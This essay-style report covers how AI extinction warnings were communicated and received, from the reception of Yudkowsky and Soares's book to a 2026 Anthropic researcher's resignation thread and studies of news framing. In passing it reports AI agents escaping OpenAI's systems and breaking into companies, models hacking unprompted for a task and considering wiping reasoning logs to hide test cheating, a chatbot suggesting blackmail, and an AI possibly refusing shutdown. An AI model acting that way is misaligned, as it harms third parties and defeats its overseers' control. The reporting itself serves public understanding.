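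On Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, Yudkowsky explained why he thinks a superintelligence that bore people no malice would still kill them. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts the premise, discussed the interview in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* and picked out its comparison to people who build a skyscraper on the site of an ant heap without trying to kill the ants. Even a sceptic could repeat this comparison accurately, unlike the phrase "death with dignity".

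The Atlantic variously presented the two authors as fatalists, authorities and fools. Its August 2025 feature, reposted by the blogger reallyducksoup as *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), described people like Soares as tilting towards "a sort of fatalism" and quoted him as saying "We've run out of time". He meant that time had run out for technical safeguards, and that what remained was to raise the alarm. Around the launch, the magazine also published a long excerpt from the book's second chapter, and then a scathing review by Adam Becker titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

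MIRI put the audience for all the interviews and appearances in the millions of views, without giving a figure for each.

### "How are you coping with the end of the world?"

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky this question, and by early December 2025 he had written at length about why he dislikes it. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he wrote that he usually answers, "By having a great distaste for drama, and remembering that it's not about me." He does not expect the journalists to understand, but the answer wastes little time.

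He thinks that most of the reporters have already planned a story about a tortured soul and an imaginary apocalypse, which readers will look at the way children look at a strange animal in a zoo. He acknowledges that some reporters are now frightened themselves and really want to know.

Yudkowsky objects to being asked how he is bearing up partly on literary grounds, because the man who goes mad as the world ends is a stock character he declines to play. He also objects that the question shifts attention to him from his claim, which is about everybody. His third objection is that people behave partly as they expect to behave, so someone who keeps repeating that a breakdown would be the natural response may be preparing to have one. If he is right, an interviewer who treats collapse as the expected reaction does some harm to the audience and also makes the story less accurate. He based this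 view on introspection and had not tested it. He made an exception for illness, for which he recommended medication if it works.

Readers argued with him in the comments. One pointed out that avoiding dramatic behaviour is easier than knowing what to do once your life plans no longer make sense. Another thought that a journalist who asks how he copes may be giving him an opening, and that he wasted it by answering with contempt.

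Yudkowsky has not always followed this principle strictly. He included his partner's grief and her daughter's lost tooth in the TIME article, perhaps because he was telling the story himself. On the book's website, in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their beliefs dramatically affect their priorities, including how they save, and recall that in 2014 Soares accepted a job at a third of his former salary to work on the problem. They mock the idea that sincere believers would take out thirty-year loans they never expect to repay, writing that "living in the shadow of annihilation doesn't have to make you stupid."

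### The reviews

People who worry about AI disagree about how to talk to everyone else. Incrementalists think moderate language keeps universities, industry and government listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrases and might turn against AI if somebody put the case bluntly. Scott Alexander described this disagreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* and noted that each side sincerely believes its own message and also happens to think it is the better public relations strategy.

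The book's reviews are a rough test of MIRI's bet, and they were split. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it "the scariest book of the year" and said the only question that mattered was whether its claim was true. That is how the authors wanted the book to be read. Other reviewers wrote about the authors' manner. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared reading the book to spending time with the most annoying students one met at college.

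Critics within the AI safety world complained about how the book was written. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, acknowledged in *More Was Possible* that the book was not for people like her, who had already read millions of words on the subject. She found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that did not quite make sense and premises that it never fully explained. Transformer's *Book Review* lamented that a book that ought to have been a wake-up call was a chore to read. The authors had moved much of their reasoning to a large online supplement, which made the book shorter and easier to sell, but reviewers judged the book itself.

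*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticised the book's policy proposals. It listed them: a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, laws making AI research a crime, and a coalition to destroy rogue data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. The airstrikes that had dominated the argument on Twitter in 2023 were now one proposal among several.

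Hostile readers also spread the book's title. The political scientist Dave Karpf read the book despite a warning from Becker, because he had made a habit of posting his irritation at such books on Bluesky. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he and Becker talked through everything that had annoyed them. Their listeners came away thinking poorly of the book but remembering its title well.

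### Prevention or despair

Soares answered the charge of fatalism by telling the Brazilian magazine Exame, in an interview published in September 2026, that "the first word of my book's title is 'if'" and that nobody has to build superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky write in the book that the default outcome is lethal "but the situation is not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it.

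As a matter of logic they are right. Setting aside every other way in which AI might kill everyone, the title concerns only the second term of a product:

chance of extinction = (chance that someone builds it) × (chance that everyone dies if someone does)

Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, if built, close to 100%, and they want governments to make building it less likely. Suppose a reader accepts 95% for that chance. If she thinks a treaty could hold the chance of anyone building superintelligence down to 20%, she should put the overall chance of extinction at 19%, which is a reason to campaign. If she thinks somebody is 90% likely to build it whatever anyone does, the overall chance is about 86%. Roose thought there was essentially no chance of stopping AI development by treaty, and he avoided a similar conclusion only because he also rejected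 the book's estimate of the danger. A reader who accepts both that estimate and Roose's view of treaties has good reason to despair, although neither the book nor Roose recommends it.

The effect of the "if" in the title depends on the text around it, which differed between the book's American and British publishers. The American publisher begins its page for Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) by saying that a scramble has put humanity "on the path to extinction", but adds in the same sentence that it is not too late to change course. The British publisher called superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" and promised an account of what survival would take. But it ended by telling readers that the world is already racing to build superintelligence and then giving the title, and the two together imply that everyone will die. Four of the sixteen endorsements in the media kit mention guardrails, prevention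 or government action, and a fifth, from the musician Grimes, mentions a brief window for decisions. The others praise the book or describe the danger.

The title is also harsher than Soares's own explanation of it. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he told Exame to read it like a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but sensible people stop first and discuss the odds afterwards. His essay the same month, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, called everyone's death "the most likely outcome", much as Yudkowsky had in TIME. The book doesn't mention this chance of survival. It says that everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die, and that this is not hyperbole. It does limit the claim to AI built with anything like current techniques and understanding, a condition that the title only implies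 with the word "it".

This made some readers trust them less. Jeremy Williams, who writes about climate change, had spent the year reading about AI but had at first left the book off his reading list. He began his review by calling the title hyperbolic (Williams, 2026, *Book review*).

Yudkowsky and Soares also propose only one kind of prevention, a treaty. They no longer offer any hope that engineers will solve alignment in time, and Kaste told NPR's listeners that Soares had given up on it. Yudkowsky had dismissed political solutions on Bankless in 2023, but by the time of the tour he was asking for nothing else, and he told Roose that any result short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The book is a doom statement that includes a remedy, and it does not meet the definition of a statement of hopelessness, but few readers can do much to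 bring that remedy about.

### Talks, films and videos in 2026

At the end of 2025, MIRI announced that it would make less new material and do more to help other people raise the alarm with their own audiences, reasoning that people listen more to voices they already trust. By March 2026 its communications team had grown from five people to thirteen. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and other researchers also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a nine-minute video of the meeting. A two-minute cut of the video went viral.

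Soares spoke at Harvard on 11 and 12 March. Harvard (2026) advertised the first talk with the American publisher's promotional text for the book, including its mentions of the path to extinction and the chance to change course. A clip from that talk spread on TikTok, according to MIRI's quarterly newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), and a survey recorded the audience's views before and after the talk. Soares later joined a panel hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed the evening by calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence.

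*The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened on 26 March, follows a film-maker who is expecting a child and wants to know whether AI will turn out all right. Yudkowsky appears in it. MIRI had no part in the production, but it urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, as it had with the book, and said it would consider helping to pay for anyone who wanted to fill a whole cinema. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). That is roughly seventy views for every ticket. As with the interviews, the shortest version of the warning reached far more people.

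Other groups paid to reach viewers. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, which drew 1.8 million. Green had separately interviewed Soares, unpaid, on his personal channel, and MIRI counted that among its favourite appearances of the tour. Asked later for his own view, Green said he leaned towards finding it silly to think AI would kill us, though "the technology is very weird!" Another YouTuber, Drew Spartz, said his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail, did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

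The campaign's effect on ordinary conversation is unclear. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that mainstream coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. But when Soares appeared on a podcast in 2026, the hosts titled the episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* and opened by saying that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. MIRI was describing press coverage and the hosts were describing everyday conversation, so they may both have been right.

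On 16 September 2026, a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back on a summer in which AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's systems and broken into other companies. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

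## The resignation post of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven messages on X, which he posted from a park bench in San Francisco's Alamo Square. He had barely any presence online, but he drew more views in one night than all the interviews on MIRI's book tour, which together drew millions.

### What Coxon wrote

In the first post, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By self-improving he meant AI that builds its own more capable successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the next two posts. In the second, Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire "real power and resources". In the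 third, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press but tell him privately that they are afraid.

He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quoted the two posts that followed. In one, Coxon wrote that the last stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat. In the other, he suggested that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon ended by asking researchers at the laboratories whether they would put their heads down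 because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

Coxon's thread is a doom statement but not a hopeless one, because he was also optimistic about coordination. Free Press Journal reported that he had lived with a persistent "feeling of impending doom", and that moving to safety research a week before he left had not relieved it. But that describes his mood, and he would have had no reason to ask his colleagues for anything if he had thought the outcome was settled.

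Readers may still have taken the thread as hopeless, because the alarming sentences came early and the proposals came late. The view counts that made it famous are for the first post, in which Coxon doesn't mention extinction, so they don't measure how many people went on to read the third post or the sixth.

### Counting the audience

The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and within another 15 minutes three AI policy accounts had quoted it. Sceptics took this as evidence of a campaign. paddo replied that it was an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. The Journal's later profile, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, supports a version between the two. Coxon said he decided on his own to leave and then took advice from friends and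 people in AI safety. Researchers at nonprofits that have warned of catastrophe for years quickly shared his statements.

People with much larger and more varied followings joined them. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, geniş yankı uyandırdı* listed the billionaire Bill Ackman, who called the post worrying, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the broadcaster Krystal Ball, and the writer Alex Berenson, who wanted a global commission on AI risks.

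On 9 September Axios reported that the post had over 110 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview with Coxon from the same day, reported over 115 million. Fortune reported over 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, and paddo found 169 million on the morning of the 13th. Roughly two thirds of the 169 million views came within about a day of the post.

At 123 million views, the post had 656,400 likes, 131,400 reposts and 14,900 comments. Added together and divided by the views, they give the share that responded:

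(656,400 + 131,400 + 14,900) ÷ 123,000,000 = 802,700 ÷ 123,000,000 ≈ 0.65%

That is one response for every 153 views, and one comment for about every 8,300. The share of people who responded was probably higher, because a person who scrolled past the post three times added three views. If the average viewer saw it three times, 41 million people saw it, and between 656,400 and 802,700 of them responded, which is 1.6% to 2%. The lower figure is correct if everyone who reposted or commented also clicked "like", and the higher one if nobody responded in two ways. Nobody outside X knows the true number of views per person.

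Huamani had treated the number of views as a number of people. Lichtenberg treated it as "over 100 million accounts", which is no better, since one account can also view a post many times and one person can run several accounts. He added that these accounts were telling the world that extinction had become an acceptable subject in politics, but for most of them the post had only appeared on a screen. Even likes are an uncertain sign of agreement, as some people click "like" to thank a person for speaking up or to find a post again later.

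As the post went from 123 million to 169 million views, it gained 133,600 likes, or 0.29% of the additional views, compared with 0.53% for the first 123 million. Reposts per view fell by about a third. Perhaps the keenest readers had arrived first, or the same people kept seeing a post they had already liked. Either way, the last 46 million views reflect less interest than the same number at the start. The counts don't measure whether any of these viewers were frightened, so evidence of that has to come from that month's polls and therapists' reports.

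### Colleagues who agreed

Hubinger replied within hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted him at 7:33 a.m. on 9 September in Europe, when it was no later than about 12:30 a.m. in San Francisco. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10%, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

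Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

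At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also called for "extreme caution", and Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents there, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board that same Wednesday. In 2023, Yudkowsky had told the Bankless hosts that Christiano was the main person with a coherent opposing view. Christiano now wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently.

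The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view admit to it after seeing others do so. The term only partly fits the laboratories, where the belief was hardly secret. Amodei and others had given journalists similar warnings for years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out. Hubinger and Marks were blunter and also admitted that their employer did not know how to solve the problem.

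### The interviews

On CNN the next evening, Coxon told Anderson Cooper that there was currently no risk of extinction. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*, he said that current models could at worst break in somewhere and do great damage to infrastructure, because they are not intelligent enough to outwit humanity. But he found the pace of progress crazy, and said that recursive self-improvement might soon begin a phase in which everyone could die. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarised this as not having to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet".

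He was less careful with his examples in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. He compared AI development to the film *Terminator*, then asked viewers to imagine that AI controlled their household utilities and refused to turn on the light. He also said the technology was safe to use in daily life.

Coxon gave his fullest explanation in an NPR interview, which WYSO carried as *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026). When the host, Scott Detrow, asked for evidence from the present, Coxon cited the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI's models had not been told to hack anyone but did so because it might help with their task, and that they had considered wiping the logs of their own reasoning to hide that they had cheated in a test. He thought an AI might similarly decide that it did not want to be turned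 off.

Detrow asked why companies continue if they believe this. Coxon compared them to Boromir in *The Lord of the Rings*, who wants to take the ring of power because he thinks he can use it for good. He said there were plenty of Gandalfs talking, "but it's currently the Boromirs acting".

He was also sceptical of hastily written regulation. He preferred that OpenAI and Anthropic share their safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe, with each other and agree not to exceed certain capabilities until they were satisfied with them. He admitted that leaving might have been a mistake, since he could have tried to make things go well from the inside. Chat GPT Is Eating the World had raised the same objection the day before. At the end of the thread, Coxon had asked other employees to call for different conditions, which they could do without resigning, but Nolan read this as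 a call to follow his lead. Coxon later said he did not necessarily think that "leaving and abandoning" the companies was the answer.

Emily Forlini complained in Fortune that posts of this kind leave the public unsettled, anxious and unsure what to do, and that Coxon had not told them. He had proposed several measures, but only companies, governments and researchers could carry them out. Readers can at least ask their representatives for Soares's treaty. Coxon told NPR's listeners to assess the arguments for themselves and to listen to people who had been making them for longer.

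### Politicians and Amodei

By the afternoon of 9 September, members of both parties in Congress had responded. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders prepared a briefing for senators the following week. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

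Sanders and Lieu had made their proposals before Coxon posted. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China in the AI race, now called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails. President Trump said that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president. The Chinese government dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

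Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, made three proposals. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies from the early stages of training, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk backed the essay. The next day, in the interview reported by Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, Amodei told Cooper, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

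He also told Cooper that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player and had criticised the industry, not the company. That is a generous reading, because Coxon had written in the thread that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon had praised Anthropic's understanding of the danger but thought the company was racing anyway.

paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that the two men agreed on the danger and disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei also told Cooper that if development went too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology, much the same argument for racing that Coxon had resigned over. Still, paddo goes too far in concluding that Amodei's agreement changed nothing. The chief executives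 of the two companies Coxon had named, who were competing for customers and investors, now publicly supported outside evaluators and a slower pace, though a promise to slow down is easier to make than to keep.

Amodei gave Cooper a reason for no longer quoting a single probability, such as his 25% of the year before. A figure like 10% sounds like a roll of the dice, he said, when the outcome depends on which path people choose:

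overall risk = (chance of the right path × risk on it) + (chance of the wrong path × risk on it)

If the two paths are equally likely, and the risk is 2% on one and 18% on the other, the overall risk is 10%. A listener who hears only the 10% may feel helpless, although taking the safer path would cut the risk by four fifths. This is a good answer to despair, but Amodei gave no figure for either path, so nobody can check how low "very low" is.

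### Why this post and not the earlier ones

Coxon was far from the first to resign with a warning. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and Coxon's had drawn 28 times as many by 13 September. A letter from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in 48 hours, and Coxon's post drew roughly 150 times as many in about the same time.

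Lichtenberg called Leike's post nearly identical, and paddo thought all three men had given the same warning, but their best-known sentences differ a good deal. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about how a company was run. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, which he did not name. Gizmodo noted with some amusement that he cited a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism" in a footnote. A stranger reading Leike's phrase or Sharma's would not learn that AI might kill him within four years. The wording probably explains part of the difference in effect, though Hinton had also talked plainly about extinction without having as large an effect.

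Several other things had changed by September 2026.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | about 1 million in 48 hours | 169 million in under five days |
| Senior colleagues agreed in public | no, by paddo's account | no, by paddo's account | yes |
| American opinion on new data centres | barely a public issue | turning from an even split to majority opposition | majority opposed |
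| AI agents had attacked a company unprompted | no known case | no known case | yes |

With three posts and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

paddo credited the endorsements, arguing that a resignation is one person's claim until the head of alignment confirms it and attaches a number. This is plausible, and Axios took the same view. The difficulty is that he replied so early that there is no record of how Coxon's post was doing without him. More than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories, Anthropic's co-founders among them, had also signed a letter in July asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI down. It did not cause anything like the same stir. Agreement among insiders was therefore not enough by itself, though a letter about "deliberately pacing" development is much easier to ignore than a colleague's estimate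 of the odds that everyone dies.

Lichtenberg put more weight on data centres. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not good, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had moved to pause or restrict them. People who already resented the industry would be quicker to believe the worst of it. But most of that resentment concerns electricity bills and land, and people can oppose a nearby data centre without thinking about superintelligence. Sharma also posted in the month when opinion was turning, but benefited very little from the change.

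Few people drew large conclusions from the attack on Hugging Face when the news broke in July, so the attack alone probably doesn't explain the reaction to the post. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained about that muted response. Seven weeks later, Coxon and Marks both cited such attacks as evidence. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models had broken into real systems during testing. The incidents may have mattered mostly as proof for Coxon's readers, because those who thought rogue AI was science fiction could look them up and find that a version of it had already happened.

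Lichtenberg's least flattering explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In this self-reinforcing process, people hear a claim, find it more plausible because it comes readily to mind, and repeat it to others who do the same, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a woman reads Hubinger's estimate in ten newspapers in a week. By the tenth it may feel like an established fact, but it is still one man's estimate, and weaker evidence than independent estimates from ten researchers would be.

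The cascade doesn't make the claim false. News of a real flood may spread through a town the same way, with most residents never looking at the river. Lichtenberg rightly concluded that Coxon's enormous reach does not make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma. It doesn't make him less credible either, so a critic who wants to dismiss the warning still has to find a fault in the argument.

A cascade also needs something to start it. Lichtenberg noted that the trigger may be as arbitrary as the timing of an algorithm or which accounts happen to share a post first. In Coxon's case, chance was not the only factor, because a national newspaper and a network of sympathetic researchers were ready that night. The cascade explanation is compatible with all the others, because an audience that distrusts the industry and has just read about rogue agents will share a warning more readily. X could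 partly test the explanation by checking its records for who shared the post and how quickly it spread before Hubinger replied.

### The charge of fear marketing

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, and reporters expected a listing within weeks at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Many people therefore read the warnings, especially Hubinger's reply, as advertising, reasoning that a product that could end the world would seem very powerful and perhaps worth investing in. Others suspected that the largest companies were plotting to bring about strict regulation that smaller rivals could not afford. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

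Coxon had anticipated the charge in his third post, where he wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". The next day he gave Axios a better answer. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, which might gain if investors came to think of AI as immensely powerful. But he had accused OpenAI by name and suggested a ban on improving its models, which would be an unlikely way to raise the price of his shares.

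His answer does not cover Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who still worked at Anthropic, or Amodei. The best evidence that they were sincere is that they and their colleagues have consistently said such things for years, since before there was a share sale to promote. Hubinger also admitted on X that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which was unlikely to help its marketing. Some people at Anthropic may well have believed the warning and also noticed that it made the company look important.

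The company's official reply was far milder than anything its researchers had posted. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Critics could also look at what companies tell investors. Under American law, a company that sells shares must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus, and its executives can face lawsuits if they mislead investors there. The day after Coxon resigned, Nolan pointed out that both companies would have to decide whether to list human extinction among those risks.

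## How news outlets framed the statements

When newspapers and broadcasters reported Coxon's resignation, their editors chose the headline, the comparison and whom to quote. Researchers have studied such choices in tens of thousands of articles about AI. Few of these studies separate claims about extinction from other coverage of AI's dangers, and the main samples end in October 2024. The counts therefore cover the open letter, the TIME article and the first wave of warnings, but there are only individual cases for the autumn of 2026.

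### Warnings before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They gathered 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India, and excluded paywalled papers such as The New York Times.

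Their method comes from frame semantics, a branch of linguistics in which a "frame" is a standard situation that a word calls to mind, with roles for the people and things in it. The frame for "warn" includes someone who warns and something they warn about. The researchers used a program to label the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, then compared how common each frame was before and after the launch. The share of warning frames roughly tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

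The number of articles grew much faster than that. The sample holds an average of 132 a month from the first period and 842 a month from the second:

before: 132 × 37.7% ≈ 50 articles a month with danger language

after: 842 × 44.8% ≈ 377 articles a month with danger language

The number of frightening articles rose to about 7.6 times its earlier level. If the wording had stayed the same, the extra coverage alone would have raised it to 6.4 times that level, so most of the increase came from the growth in the total number of articles.

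These figures are not specific to extinction. One of Ryazanov and colleagues' examples of the warning frame is about artists who warn against AI-generated images. Two people also sorted 400 of the danger sentences by hand. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the rise came from sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28% by one person's count and 30.5% by the other's. Doom statements probably fall mostly into this group, but so do vague remarks about "AI risks".

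Two other teams looked only at headlines. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 from British newspapers between January and May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The largest group, 248 headlines or 37%, fell under "impending danger", and left-wing and right-wing papers alike contributed to it. These headlines were not all about extinction. One reported Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", while another was about robots taking people's jobs. Roe and Perkins counted the Musk headline as alarming, although the word was his, because someone at the newspaper had chosen to quote it. That rule is sensible for studying editors' choices, but it groups newspapers that exaggerate with those that accurately report someone else's alarm.

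Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, measured what they call AI anxiety in 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries. The term describes the headlines, and they did not study readers. Their index combines nine features of wording, such as whether a headline makes AI the subject of the sentence, describes it as doing something only humans do, or mentions a danger. After the launch of ChatGPT, the index rose by 61% in the regional papers and fell by 7% in the national ones. They suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI rushed into the subject. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper that had covered AI for some time through local stories, had the lowest score of the ten.

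The index is a rough measure because it gives easy-to-read headlines higher anxiety scores and its nine features are only loosely correlated. Their reliability score is 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

### How often extinction comes up

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk, summarise each one and sort the summaries into categories. The existential risk category covered human extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI that works against human interests.

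Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles, or about 1,180, which is less than 3% of all 42,853 articles. About half of the 16,312 (50.6%) dealt with risks to society, mostly lost jobs and political deception, and about a third (32.9%) with legal matters such as privacy and discrimination.

The researchers checked the model against 1,060 summaries that two of them had sorted by hand. They dropped several categories on which it did badly and kept those in which it found at least 70% of the cases. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 7%. They could also read only about a quarter of the articles they found, because the rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall.

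Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles against 6.8%. Sorting articles into broad categories would have hidden this difference, as another study by the same team that year illustrates. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven standard categories, none of them specific to extinction. One category, "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", appeared in 20% of the American articles. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind. The 20% therefore includes many articles about unreliable software and is not the share of doom coverage.

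For her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release for articles about AI wiping out humanity, AI taking control, or autonomous weapons. She found 423 articles and judged 196 of them relevant. Most of these mentioned the risk only in passing.

She then read five articles closely. They typically quoted an influential person's warning and then moved on to another subject. A piece in The Herald briefly mentioned the "existential threat", then turned to disinformation and what AI might do for Scottish industry. Hardly any of the five explained how the catastrophe would happen.

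Horváthová openly opposes talk of distant apocalypses, and she picked the five articles for their variety, so they cannot show what was typical. Her finding about the 196 articles is more credible because it goes against what a critic of apocalyptic coverage might hope to find. The public saw many mentions of extinction but few articles about it.

| Study | Material | Period | Extinction counted separately? |
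|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 free news sites | June 2022 to May 2023 | no |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 1,682 headlines, ten newspapers | June 2022 to May 2023 | no |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines | January to May 2023 | no |
| Horváthová | 196 British articles, five read closely | November 2022 to May 2023 | yes, together with autonomous weapons |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles that report a harm or risk | January 2022 to October 2024 | yes, 7.24% of articles |
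| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles that report a harm or risk | January 2022 to October 2024 | no |

### From an estimate to a forecast

Hubinger's "more than 10%" was his own estimate for the next decade. If a journalist leaves out "in his view", the figure sounds like a measurement. Without the figure, "AI could kill all humans" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or nine in ten. Changing "could" to "will" makes it a forecast that Hubinger did not make, since someone who puts the risk a little above 10% presumably expects humanity to survive the decade.

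Most coverage of Coxon and Hubinger did not present the risk as a certainty. Financial Express quoted Hubinger's words "AI could kill all humans" in its headline. Eastern Eye called the estimate a "prediction" but gave the number. Axios kept the qualifier "in his view", though its opening sentence described researchers who "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction. "Calculate" suggests that they derive the figure from data, but a p(doom) is a judgement.

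A headline could just as accurately have said that a senior Anthropic researcher thinks humanity will probably survive the next ten years, but a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies is more newsworthy. Leading with the danger does not mislead readers if they can still find the probability, who estimated it and the ten-year period further down.

Researchers could test this with fairly little effort by recording whether each article that mentions an estimate also gives those three details. The program that Ryazanov and colleagues used already labels the speaker of each warning. They reported how often AI appeared in the content of a warning, but not how often the speaker was missing.

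### Airliners, bombs and fads

Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe.

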